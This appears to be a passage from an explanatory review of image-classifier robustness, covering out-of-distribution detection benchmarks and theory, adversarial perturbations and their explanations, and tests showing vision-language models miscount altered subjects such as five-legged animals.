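The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second penalises the network if, given an outlier, it doesn't spread its probability equally over all labels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The network's confidence can then be used to detect outliers.

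This method's weakness is that someone has to choose the outliers. Hein and colleagues used noise. For each noise image, they searched nearby for the version that the network classified with the highest confidence, then trained the network to be unsure about it. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for noise found by such a search rose from 0.035 to 0.999, but the AUROC for CIFAR-100 pictures barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852.

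Li, Lu and colleagues found something similar when they gave a network an extra class for unknown things. They used keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. In a separate experiment, outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of known objects. This is a serious drawback, because those pictures had a correct label that the network could have found.

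### Two thousand outliers that look familiar

Researchers long tested ImageNet detectors on material such as close-ups of textures or computer-generated blobs. A detector can recognise some of these from simple image statistics, without using any information about objects. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-O as a companion to their set of misclassified photographs. They started with ImageNet-22K, the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from, and removed those classes. They kept the remaining pictures that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the 1,000 classes, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. The T-Rex from the first section is one example.

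They measured detection with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flags. The AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. The test mixes the 2,000 outliers with 10,000 ordinary validation images, 50 from each of 200 classes, so random flagging has a precision of 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%.

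With confidence as the score, ResNet-50 got 16.2%, slightly worse than chance. As with ImageNet-A, the way the images were selected made this result almost inevitable for ResNet-50, so DenseNet-121's 16.1% is much more informative. Larger and newer designs did a little better, with 18.0% for a 152-layer ResNet and 24.8% for the vision transformer DeiT-base. Other detectors hardly helped. Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability made almost no difference, and training an extra part of the network to estimate confidence lowered the score to 14.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues left out outlier exposure because its developers could not get it to work on ImageNet at the usual image size.

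ImageNet-O shows that many clear photographs of unknown objects get confident labels from several networks but, like its companion set, it can't show how common such photographs are. Results on less selective tests are better but still poor. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, using scores based on logits. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, an average of over 60% of unfamiliar images also passed as familiar (a measure called FPR95).

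### Near and far outliers in recent tests

Researchers call outliers "near" if they resemble the known classes and "far" if they are more obviously different. The table shows some recent results for both. The confidence scores come from *AOE* (2026), a paper on outlier exposure. The other rows come from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), whose method uses CLIP to compare an image with texts for the known labels and with "negative" texts for other things.

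| Known classes | Detector | Near outliers: AUROC / FPR95 | Far outliers: AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 88.0% / 48.2% | 90.7% / 31.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence | 80.3% / 54.8% | 77.8% / 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP, negative texts | 91.8% / 37.3% (CIFAR-100) | 100% / 0% (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP, negative texts | 84.2% / 60.1% (CIFAR-10) | 99.97% / 0.01% (handwritten digits) |
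| ImageNet | CLIP, negative texts | 84.2% / 60.9% (NINCO) | 96.7% / 18.2% (Textures) |

NINCO is a set of photographs that contain no object from ImageNet's list of labels. The CLIP method does much better on far outliers than on near ones. It separates handwritten digits from photographs almost perfectly, but its FPR95 is about 60% on the near outliers for ImageNet. The weak results on near outliers are more striking because CLIP's training data probably included many objects of the "unknown" classes, so these pictures are unfamiliar only with respect to the list of labels.

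The pattern is less clear for plain confidence. On CIFAR-100, near outliers were slightly easier to detect than far ones. A network with 100 similar classes may assign low confidence to many familiar images, which would make low confidence a poor sign that an image is unfamiliar.

The best detector also depends on the outliers. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares many methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Averaged over three far out-of-distribution sets, the AUROC was 89.5% for the energy score, 87.6% for confidence after temperature scaling, 85.2% for plain confidence and 74.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis results varied widely between sets. The method scored 89.8% on close-ups of textures, slightly above the energy score's 88.7%, but 63.7% on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, where the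 energy score reached 90.6%.

Other papers report similar reversals. In *RankOOD* (2025), the method G-ODIN was the best on far outliers for CIFAR-100 but the worst on near outliers for every dataset. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a method based on class averages gained a lot on far outliers, especially textures, but consistently lost accuracy on a difficult near set. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes strong dataset-specific biases in several existing detectors. An engineer who picks a detector by its average score may therefore get one that is bad at detecting the outliers that matter for the application.

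### Does one odd detail go unnoticed?

If near outliers are often harder to detect than far ones, an image made entirely of familiar parts might be the hardest to detect. In a picture of a five-legged dog, for example, the fur, ears, snout and legs are all familiar, and only the number of legs is wrong.

A rough calculation supports this for the distance detector. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer before the logits. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed, each rescaled to a standard deviation of one. The squared distance between an ordinary picture and its class average is then about 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. An odd detail that moves one feature by five standard deviations, a very large change, adds only about 25, which is too little to stand out from the variation between ordinary pictures. Moving every feature by half a standard deviation adds about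 512, eight times the standard deviation of the squared distance. Real features are neither independent nor normally distributed, but a sum over many features can still hide a large change in one of them.

A detector that used only the right feature would easily find the odd detail, but nobody can say in advance which feature that will be. When Li, Lu and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the directions in feature space that best separated one set of outliers from ImageNet, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For one transformer, they then tested the directions chosen for one set of outliers on two other sets, and the detector did worse on those.

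Sometimes the network lacks the features needed to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis detector got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training hadn't required the network to separate cats from dogs, so it gave both almost the same features.

A related explanation is the familiarity hypothesis, which *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) credits to Dietterich and Guyer. The hypothesis is that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A teapot would get a low score because it has no fur, wheels or wings, but a dog with an extra leg would not, because it has every feature a dog should have. The paper reports that methods based only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies caused by new features, and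 that also measuring what the familiar features fail to explain reduced these misses.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, suggest that the last layer makes the problem worse. It multiplies each feature by a weight for each label, so a feature with small weights for every label barely affects the logits, even when the image activates it strongly. Such a feature is of little use for choosing between known classes but might reveal an unknown one. In their experiments, a detector that combined the features from before and after this multiplication did significantly better than earlier methods.

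Images of odd details are likely to cause trouble, but they are not the hardest to recognize as unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues found that scores based on logits barely separated close-ups of striped textures from ordinary ImageNet pictures, although the close-ups contain no complete object. The noise that Hein and colleagues found by searching is even harder. The AUROC was 0.035, which means the network was almost always more confident about the noise than about real photographs.

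The near sets don't test the claim directly either, because they contain unknown classes rather than known objects with one thing wrong. A direct test would compare a detector's scores for pairs of images that differ only in the odd detail, such as the same dog with four legs and with five.

### What a detector can learn in theory

Fang and colleagues examined whether any algorithm could learn to recognise unfamiliar images from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best possible result as its training set grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar images under consideration. They prove that detection is not learnable in general. One obstacle is that when the same image can come from either source, no rule can be right about it every time.

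*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, but becomes learnable when a minimum distance $\tau$ separates them. Accepting an image only if it lies within $\tau$ of some training image then works, because no unfamiliar image is that close. This rule does reject familiar images that are far from every training image, but this becomes rarer as the training set grows. Without a minimum distance, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images could run arbitrarily close to the training images, and infinitely many boundaries fit any finite training set.

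This matches the practical results fairly well. Handwritten digits are far from photographs of animals by almost any measure, while the dogs in the experiment above were very close to the cats. Whether a minimum distance exists also depends on the features, so better features can turn an impossible case into an easy one. Li, Lu and colleagues found that such progress is slow. They trained a simple linear classifier on the features of ImageNet pictures and near outliers, which gives it information that no real detector has. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might reduce it.

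Fang and colleagues showed that, for a standard type of network and with no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but at the usual size, with 256 possible values for each number, there are more than $10^{362{,}000}$ of them, so a guarantee that relies on ever more training data is of little practical use.

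Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work everywhere. A one-dimensional example from Li, Lu and colleagues helps to explain why. Familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of one. A detector based on a perfect model of the familiar values treats values as more suspicious the further they are from 0, and its AUROC works out to about 0.86. A detector that simply treats higher values as more suspicious gets 0.92, although it describes the familiar values badly. If the unfamiliar values are centred on −2 instead, the first detector still gets 0.86, but the second gets only 0.08. The best detector therefore depends on what the outliers are like, which can't be learned from the familiar examples.

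### Is abstaining still worth it?

These results rule out a detector that catches every unfamiliar image, but a weak detector can still be useful. Garov and Chaudhuri describe detecting unfamiliar images and declining to classify them as the simplest way to deal with the problem. Suppose a batch contains 950 familiar and 50 unfamiliar pictures, and the detector flags 5% of the familiar ones (about 48) and 40% of the unfamiliar ones (20). A person who checks these 68 pictures finds 20 of the 50 unfamiliar ones, while 68 pictures chosen at random would contain only three or four.

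Flagging a familiar picture can also help avoid wrong labels if the picture is ambiguous, such as a photograph that shows objects from several classes. Hendrycks and colleagues measure this benefit directly by letting a classifier label only the pictures it is most confident about and recording its accuracy on those. Li, Lu and colleagues criticise scores based on logits because they don't distinguish unfamiliar pictures from ambiguous ones. That criticism is fair for a detector whose only purpose is to recognise unfamiliar images.

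Abstaining can't help with confident mistakes, because a classifier that labels a sofa "leopard" with 99% confidence won't send the image to a person for correction. Abstaining is also less useful when the picture is unusual but the object is known. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that for noisy images, or medical images from another hospital, users may prefer a classifier that can still identify what is shown to one that only flags the image as unusual.

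## How do deliberately altered images differ from rare natural ones?

The photos of the swimming alligator and the cow on the beach fool classifiers by accident. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes to fool a classifier, such as the faint noise that made a network label a king penguin "chihuahua".

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that AlexNet and other networks classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label. They succeeded with every picture they tried. For one randomly chosen set, they made AlexNet label every picture "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a typical digital picture.

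Random noise affects a classifier far less than similarly small changes computed to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues tested three small networks on handwritten digits. The networks misclassified 2.0 to 2.1% of the unaltered test pictures and 2.2 to 2.6% of the same pictures with random noise added. When the researchers computed changes of about the same size for a particular network, that network misclassified every picture.

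### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that misclassified images sit in rare "pockets" scattered among the normal ones. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which starts from a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If someone adds a change $\eta$ to the picture $x$, the score moves by

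$$w \cdot (x + \eta) - w \cdot x = w \cdot \eta$$

Suppose no input may change by more than $\epsilon$. The score rises most if inputs with positive weights go up by $\epsilon$ and those with negative weights go down by $\epsilon$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight is 0.01 and each input changes by 2/255, the score rises by about 12. In the first section's example, the logits for dog, cat and sofa were 4, 2 and 1. Adding 12 to the logit for "cat" would raise its probability from 0.11 to over 0.9999, although a person would probably not notice the change to the picture.

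Random noise has little effect on the score because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 2/255 at random, the score typically shifts by only about 0.03.

Deep networks with ReLUs are linear within each region of inputs, though not overall. Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear explanation to find harmful changes to images with little computation. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. A network that compares inputs with stored examples misclassified 55.4%, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. When Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image by increasing amounts in a harmful direction, the wrong label stayed the same over a long stretch, which is evidence against the idea that misclassified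 images lie in small, isolated pockets.

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) challenges the linear explanation, pointing to experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that the number of inputs is not the cause, and that perturbations work when the boundary between two classes lies close to the pictures. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, and the classes differ by 1 in the first number and by 0.01 in the second. A classifier that uses only the second number can sort the pictures perfectly, but a change of 0.01 is enough to flip its answer.

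The formula $\epsilon m n$ doesn't show whether the change in score is large compared with the score of an unaltered picture, which is also a sum over 150,528 inputs and could be just as large. Goodfellow and colleagues explain how many small changes can add up, but not why training produces weights that make the total large compared with normal differences between scores.

### Printed pictures, stickers and written words

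A perturbation that depends on exact pixel values might no longer fool a classifier after the image is printed and photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested this by printing altered and unaltered pictures on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone and giving the photographs to an ImageNet classifier. They used 102 pictures in each experiment.

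In one experiment, images were altered by three methods, then printed and photographed. With the coarsest method and the largest alterations printed, the classifier got about two thirds of the photographed images wrong. It also got 20% of the unaltered images wrong after printing, so the alterations added about 43 percentage points. The subtlest method fooled the classifier much less often after printing, because printing and photographing destroyed most of the fine changes. The classifier got only 1% of those altered images right before printing but 60% afterwards, compared with 71% of the unaltered ones.

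An attacker can also choose which pictures to use. When Kurakin and colleagues printed only pictures that the classifier had already misclassified with high confidence, the classifier got just 5% of the coarsely altered ones right.

Other attacks are easy to see. Kurakin and colleagues describe how Sharif and others fooled face recognition by making large changes to only the frames of a person's glasses. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) mentions printed stickers that fool a classifier. Gupta and Passerone's *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists printed patches and stickers among the most common physical attacks. A conspicuous sticker probably works much like the leopard print on the sofa, by adding strong evidence for one label that outweighs the evidence from the object. People notice the sticker but still recognize the object.

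A written word can also mislead models like CLIP. Text in a training picture often appears in its caption, so it is a strong cue for the model. A note that reads "teapot" can therefore make the model classify the mug it is attached to as a teapot. Making such a note takes no computation. Words also appear by accident in ordinary photographs, on T-shirts and shop signs for example, so the same picture could be a deliberate trick or a coincidence.

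### Size, visibility and transfer

A computed perturbation can be invisible, while anyone can see the difference between an alligator in water and one on land. Changing each of a picture's 150,528 input values by 2/255 moves it a distance of about 3, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post about adversarial examples.

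However, computed changes can affect people too. The post describes experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who trained networks to resist small perturbations and then computed larger ones against them, up to a distance of 30. These larger perturbations changed the answers of people who viewed the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

An attacker usually computes a perturbation for a particular picture and network, whereas researchers find natural failures by running a classifier on many existing photographs.

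Deliberately altered images and rare natural ones can both transfer, so that an image that fools one network also fools another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that most computed perturbations transfer only between networks of the same family, while the photographs in ImageNet-A defeated every family they tested. But PE-Core and other recent networks classify most of those photographs correctly.

Whether a perturbation computed for one network also fools another depends heavily on its size. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of digit images. Perturbations computed for one network made the other misclassify 5.9% of the images. Enlarging the perturbations by more than half raised this to 43%. Perturbations can also transfer between families of networks. Gupta and Passerone computed perturbations against ConvNeXt, a convolutional network,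 and tested them on ImageBind, a transformer. On a ten-class part of ImageNet, the accuracy of a classifier using ImageBind's features fell from 100% to 74.8%.

### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations work because networks use patterns that really do predict the label, although people don't notice them. In their definitions, a picture $x$ has a label $y$ of either +1 or −1, and a feature $f$ turns the picture into a number with an average of zero. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

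$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the most harmful change $\delta$ from a set of allowed small changes $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust. The second number in the two-number example is such a feature, because it sorts the pictures perfectly until someone changes it by 0.01.

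To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues deliberately built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. For each training picture, they chose a new label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. They altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label.
3. They trained a new network on the altered pictures with the new labels, then tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

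The new network must have learned something from the nearly invisible changes that also helps with ordinary pictures. With random new labels, it got 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each class got its own fixed wrong label, so all dogs became "cat". A network that learned the visible features would then call an ordinary dog a cat, yet the new network still got 43.7% right.

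This also helps explain why perturbations computed for one network can fool others, since networks trained on similar pictures probably learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the stricter set. The designs that learned more from it were also easier to fool with perturbations computed for the original network.

But not every perturbation that fools a network relies on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that don't, and that a new network can't learn anything useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as they seem, arguing that if they were, a network should also be able to learn good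 general-purpose features from them.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns used to alter images are small parts of features that people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that depends on a tiny patch of whiskers is easy to fool with a small change, even though whiskers are a sensible sign of a cat.

Ilyas and colleagues' explanation fits computed noise much better than it fits the leopard-print sofa. The sofa's spots mislead the classifier even though they are easy to see and survive any small change to the image, which makes them a robust feature by the researchers' own definitions.

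### Are both failures shortcuts?

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, offer an explanation that covers both kinds of failure. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing once position no longer predicted the label.

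Classifiers can use grass, leopard spots and invisible patterns as shortcuts, just as position was used here. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations are "at least partly" a result of shortcuts. They recommend testing with both adversarial attacks, for a particular model's worst case, and ImageNet-A, for especially difficult natural images.

The shortcut explanation accounts well for the sofa and the cow on the beach, but less well for computed noise. Unlike the linear explanation, it doesn't predict that a change of 2/255 will be enough. It also doesn't easily cover a school bus in a strange position, where the main problem may be that the usual view of the bus is missing, rather than that a cue is misleading. The idea of a shortcut is also so general that almost any failure outside the training distribution could be attributed to one after the fact.

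### Does protection against one help with the other?

If deliberately altered images and rare natural ones fooled classifiers for exactly the same reason, a method that removed one kind of failure should reduce the other. Adversarial training adds correctly labeled altered images to the training set and keeps computing new ones as the network changes. It can work well against perturbations: in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

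Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, didn't help with rare photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues report that accuracy on the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A was 2.17% for a normally trained ResNet-50 and 1.68% for a network with adversarial training. The difference is only about 37 photographs, and they tested only one adversarially trained network, so this is weak evidence that adversarial training does harm. The lack of any gain is more informative, because training on more pictures did raise accuracy.

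This result makes sense because adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for images within a small distance of each training picture, and a photo of an alligator in water is far outside that distance. The training also discourages the network from using non-robust features, which can lower its accuracy if those features were useful.

Gupta and Passerone report, citing another group's experiments, that adversarial training can make networks worse at classifying some out-of-distribution images. They also describe a method by Shu and others that alters the style and appearance of training images instead of individual pixels. This method made networks better at handling changes in style and appearance. What a network learns to resist seems to depend on which changes its training includes.

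High accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't protect a network against attack. Gupta and Passerone tested a large ConvNeXt network that correctly classified every picture in a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell to 89.4% under a simple attack and to 8.4% under a stronger one, though they allowed changes much larger than 2/255. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the general claim in its title.

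### Chance and search

With $F(x)$ again equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, an ordinary accuracy test estimates the average $\mathbb{E}[F(x)]$. An attacker looks for the worst change instead, which leads to a different failure rate:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} F(x + \delta)\right]$$

For the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues, the first rate was about 2% and the second was 100%. In the linear example, random noise has less than a one in $10^{234}$ chance of raising the score by even 1, but someone who knows the weights can raise it by 12 without trial and error.

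A classifier can seem perfect on random inputs and still be vulnerable to deliberately altered ones. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial problem in which a network has to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres with the same centre but different sizes. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its internal boundary was wrong in most directions, so it would still misclassify some points. The classes differ only in their distance from the centre, so it's hard to blame these errors on a misleading background or texture.

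Gilmer and colleagues prove that on these spheres, for any model, the error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. On a sphere with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that covers even a small share of the surface. Most correctly classified points can therefore be close to an error even when the error rate is tiny. If one point in 10 million is misclassified, it takes about 7 million random tests to have an even chance of finding an error, but a search that uses the network's calculations can need far fewer.

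A low failure rate on natural images limits accidental errors, but people can still search for the images that fail, just as they can search for perturbations that cause errors. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by filtering existing photographs, without computing any perturbations. Anyone who can test photographs on a classifier can find its failures the same way, even if those failures would rarely occur by chance.

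## Do vision-language models notice the detail that breaks a pattern?

Most of the failures described so far involve a wrong label. A vision-language model that answers questions about images can get the label right and still miss the detail that makes a picture unusual. For example, it may recognise a five-legged dog as a dog but say it has four legs.

Researchers test this with counterfactual images, which show a familiar subject with one of its usual features changed. A model's prior is what it has learned is typical of the subject, regardless of the particular image. If a model is asked how many legs a dog has in an ordinary picture, the prior and a careful count both give four, so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. The two give different answers when the picture has been changed to show a dog with a different number of legs.

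### A fifth leg and a fourth stripe

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, introduced VLMBias, a test with 464 different pictures at three sizes each. They had an image generator draw 91 well-known animal species and add one leg to each, then checked the results by hand. This gave 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Other pictures show an Adidas shoe with four stripes instead of three, a flag with one star too many, or a Sudoku grid with an extra row. The questions are neutral, such as how many legs the animal has.

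Vo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models recognised every subject and answered every question correctly. The table shows the models' average results on the test pictures. The last column gives the share of answers that matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted, usually the normal number.

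| Subject | Correct | Predicted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average | 17.05% | 75.7% |

The average slightly overstates how well the models counted because it includes the illusions. Without them, the average accuracy is 11.4%. The illusions have yes-or-no questions, so guessing gives 50%, and half of the pictures were unaltered. GPT-4.1 was right on 92.2% of the unaltered illusions but only 5.1% of the altered ones, where the well-known answer is wrong.

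However, Vo and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They report that some models, including o4-mini, could count the four stripes when the altered Adidas logo was on a white background, so they put the logos on shoes and cars instead. The 17% is therefore not an estimate of how often these models fail on unusual pictures in general.

The models' stated confidence did not help identify their errors. Vo and colleagues ran the test five times with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then asked each model how confident it was. The models averaged 91% confidence and 18% accuracy. Repeating a question rarely helped either, because the models gave the same answer about 93% of the time.

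People can easily see the extra legs if they have enough time, but they too fall back on what they know when they only get a glimpse. In a separate experiment, 78 volunteers viewed some of the animals for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. They counted the legs of altered animals correctly 93.8% of the time when they had 2 seconds, but only half the time when they had 0.2 seconds. About a third of their answers at 0.2 seconds gave the animal's usual number of legs.

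### A pattern invented for the test

The patterned grids are useful because the models can't have learned the pattern from their training data. Vo and colleagues drew square grids with 6 to 12 cells per side and put circles or tally marks in each cell. Cells at the edge contain one mark, and the number increases towards the centre. In a grid with $G$ cells per side, the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ contains

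$$n = \min(r,\; c,\; G+1-r,\; G+1-c)$$

marks. In a 12 × 12 grid, for example, the cell in row 3 and column 5 should have three.

The researchers then changed one cell in each grid by adding or removing a tally mark, removing a circle, or replacing a circle with another shape. The models had to count the marks in that cell. They were right 22.4% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers gave the number that would fit the pattern.

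Knowledge of the world can't explain these errors, because the pattern was new. Vo and colleagues conclude that the surrounding cells influence how a model reads a single cell. If so, the picture itself can create a prior, and a model might miss one odd item among many similar ones even if it knows nothing about them.

Reading the wrong cell could produce much the same result. In the example above, the cells to the left and right of the altered cell each contain three marks, while those above and below contain two and four. For most positions, two of the four neighbours have the number that the pattern predicts for the altered cell. If a model often read a neighbouring cell by mistake, about half of those misreadings would therefore give the pattern's number, even if the model had no expectation about the altered cell. Some of the others would give the right number by accident.

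The test can't rule this out, because Vo and colleagues didn't include the grids when they checked the models on unaltered pictures. About 34% of the answers on grids matched neither the true number nor the pattern, compared with under 4% for animals, so misreading was clearly more common with grids. Grids with random numbers of marks would show how well the models can find and read a particular cell when there is no pattern to follow.

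### Rabbits with four ears

Some pictures in VLMBias require counting many items, such as the stripes of a flag, which makes it hard to separate the influence of a prior from difficulty with counting. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses mostly small numbers. It contains 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, including a rabbit with four ears, a hand with seven fingers and a car with six wheels. The pictures in each pair have the same background, lighting and viewpoint and differ only in the number of one part. The researchers checked every pair by hand.

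The main version of the test offers four answers: the true number, the usual number and two others. For a parrot with four legs, the options are two, three, four and five. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 14 open models and two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They switched reasoning off by default, so the models answered without first working through the problem in text.

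Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, 39.1% of answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave one of the other two wrong numbers. The usual number made up 77% of the errors, compared with the 33% expected if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. When the models had to complete a sentence instead of choosing from a list, their accuracy on altered pictures was 46.8%.

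A high score on normal pictures did not predict a high score on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures.

People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, but each of their answers was a majority vote among 25 people, while the models' answers weren't combined this way. If each person were right only 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. Voting probably explains only a little of the gap between people and models, though, because the volunteers in the VLMBias experiment answered individually and still scored 93.8% after two seconds.

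Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions because vision-language models tend to answer "yes". That tendency makes two other VLMBias results harder to interpret. Asked whether an altered subject had its normal number of parts, the five models correctly answered "no" only 25.1% of the time. Vo and colleagues also showed the models normal and altered versions of an animal side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" 11.8% of the time. "No" was always the right answer in both tests, so a model that always says "yes" would score zero even if it had no expectation about how many legs an animal has.

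### Recalling the number or counting badly?

Alzahrani and colleagues propose that a model recognises the subject after a shallow look and then recalls the usual number instead of counting. They compare this to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking. They argue that if the models were just bad at counting, their errors would be spread over different numbers.

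That argument doesn't rule out that a model relies on its prior because it counts badly. As with the spotted sofa, Bayes' rule combines the evidence in the picture with how common each possibility is. Suppose four-legged dogs are 10,000 times as common as five-legged ones in a model's training data. If the model counts legs poorly, and the evidence it gets from the picture favours five by only 100 to 1, "four" is still the better answer by 100 to 1. If it counted reliably and the evidence favoured five by a million to 1, "five" would be the better answer by 100 to 1. A model that counts badly should therefore give the usual number when it's unsure, so its errors would cluster at that number. The 77% shows that priors influence the answers, but not that the models could have counted correctly without them.

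Some results do point to weak counting. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the true number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on normal pictures showed no such decline, presumably because a model can recall that a spider has eight legs without counting them. Flags show a similar effect. Models scored 9.3% on the flags in VLMBias, which include large numbers of stars and stripes, but about 78% on the flags in CounterCount, such as a Japanese flag with two red circles. CounterCount also used newer models, so the number of items to count may not explain the whole difference.

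In a more direct test, Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini and GPT-4.1 two correctly labelled examples, a normal four-legged animal and one altered to have five legs, before asking about another animal. In the strongest version, they told the models that the labels were verified and hinted that the new animal had an unusual number of legs.

| | o4-mini: correct / usual number | GPT-4.1: correct / usual number |
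|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.2% / 97.3% | 9.5% / 79.7% |
| Two labelled examples | 1.8% / 80.5% | 25.3% / 70.7% |
| Verified examples and a hint | 8.3% / 13.0% | 60.8% / 30.4% |

With the hint, o4-mini largely stopped giving the usual number, but still only 8.3% of its answers were right, and nearly 79% were now some other wrong number. Relying on the prior therefore can't have been its only problem.

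GPT-4.1's higher score of 60.8% isn't good evidence of counting either. The hint rules out the usual number, and the altered example had five legs. Since 68 of the 91 test animals have five legs, a model could score 75% by always answering "five".

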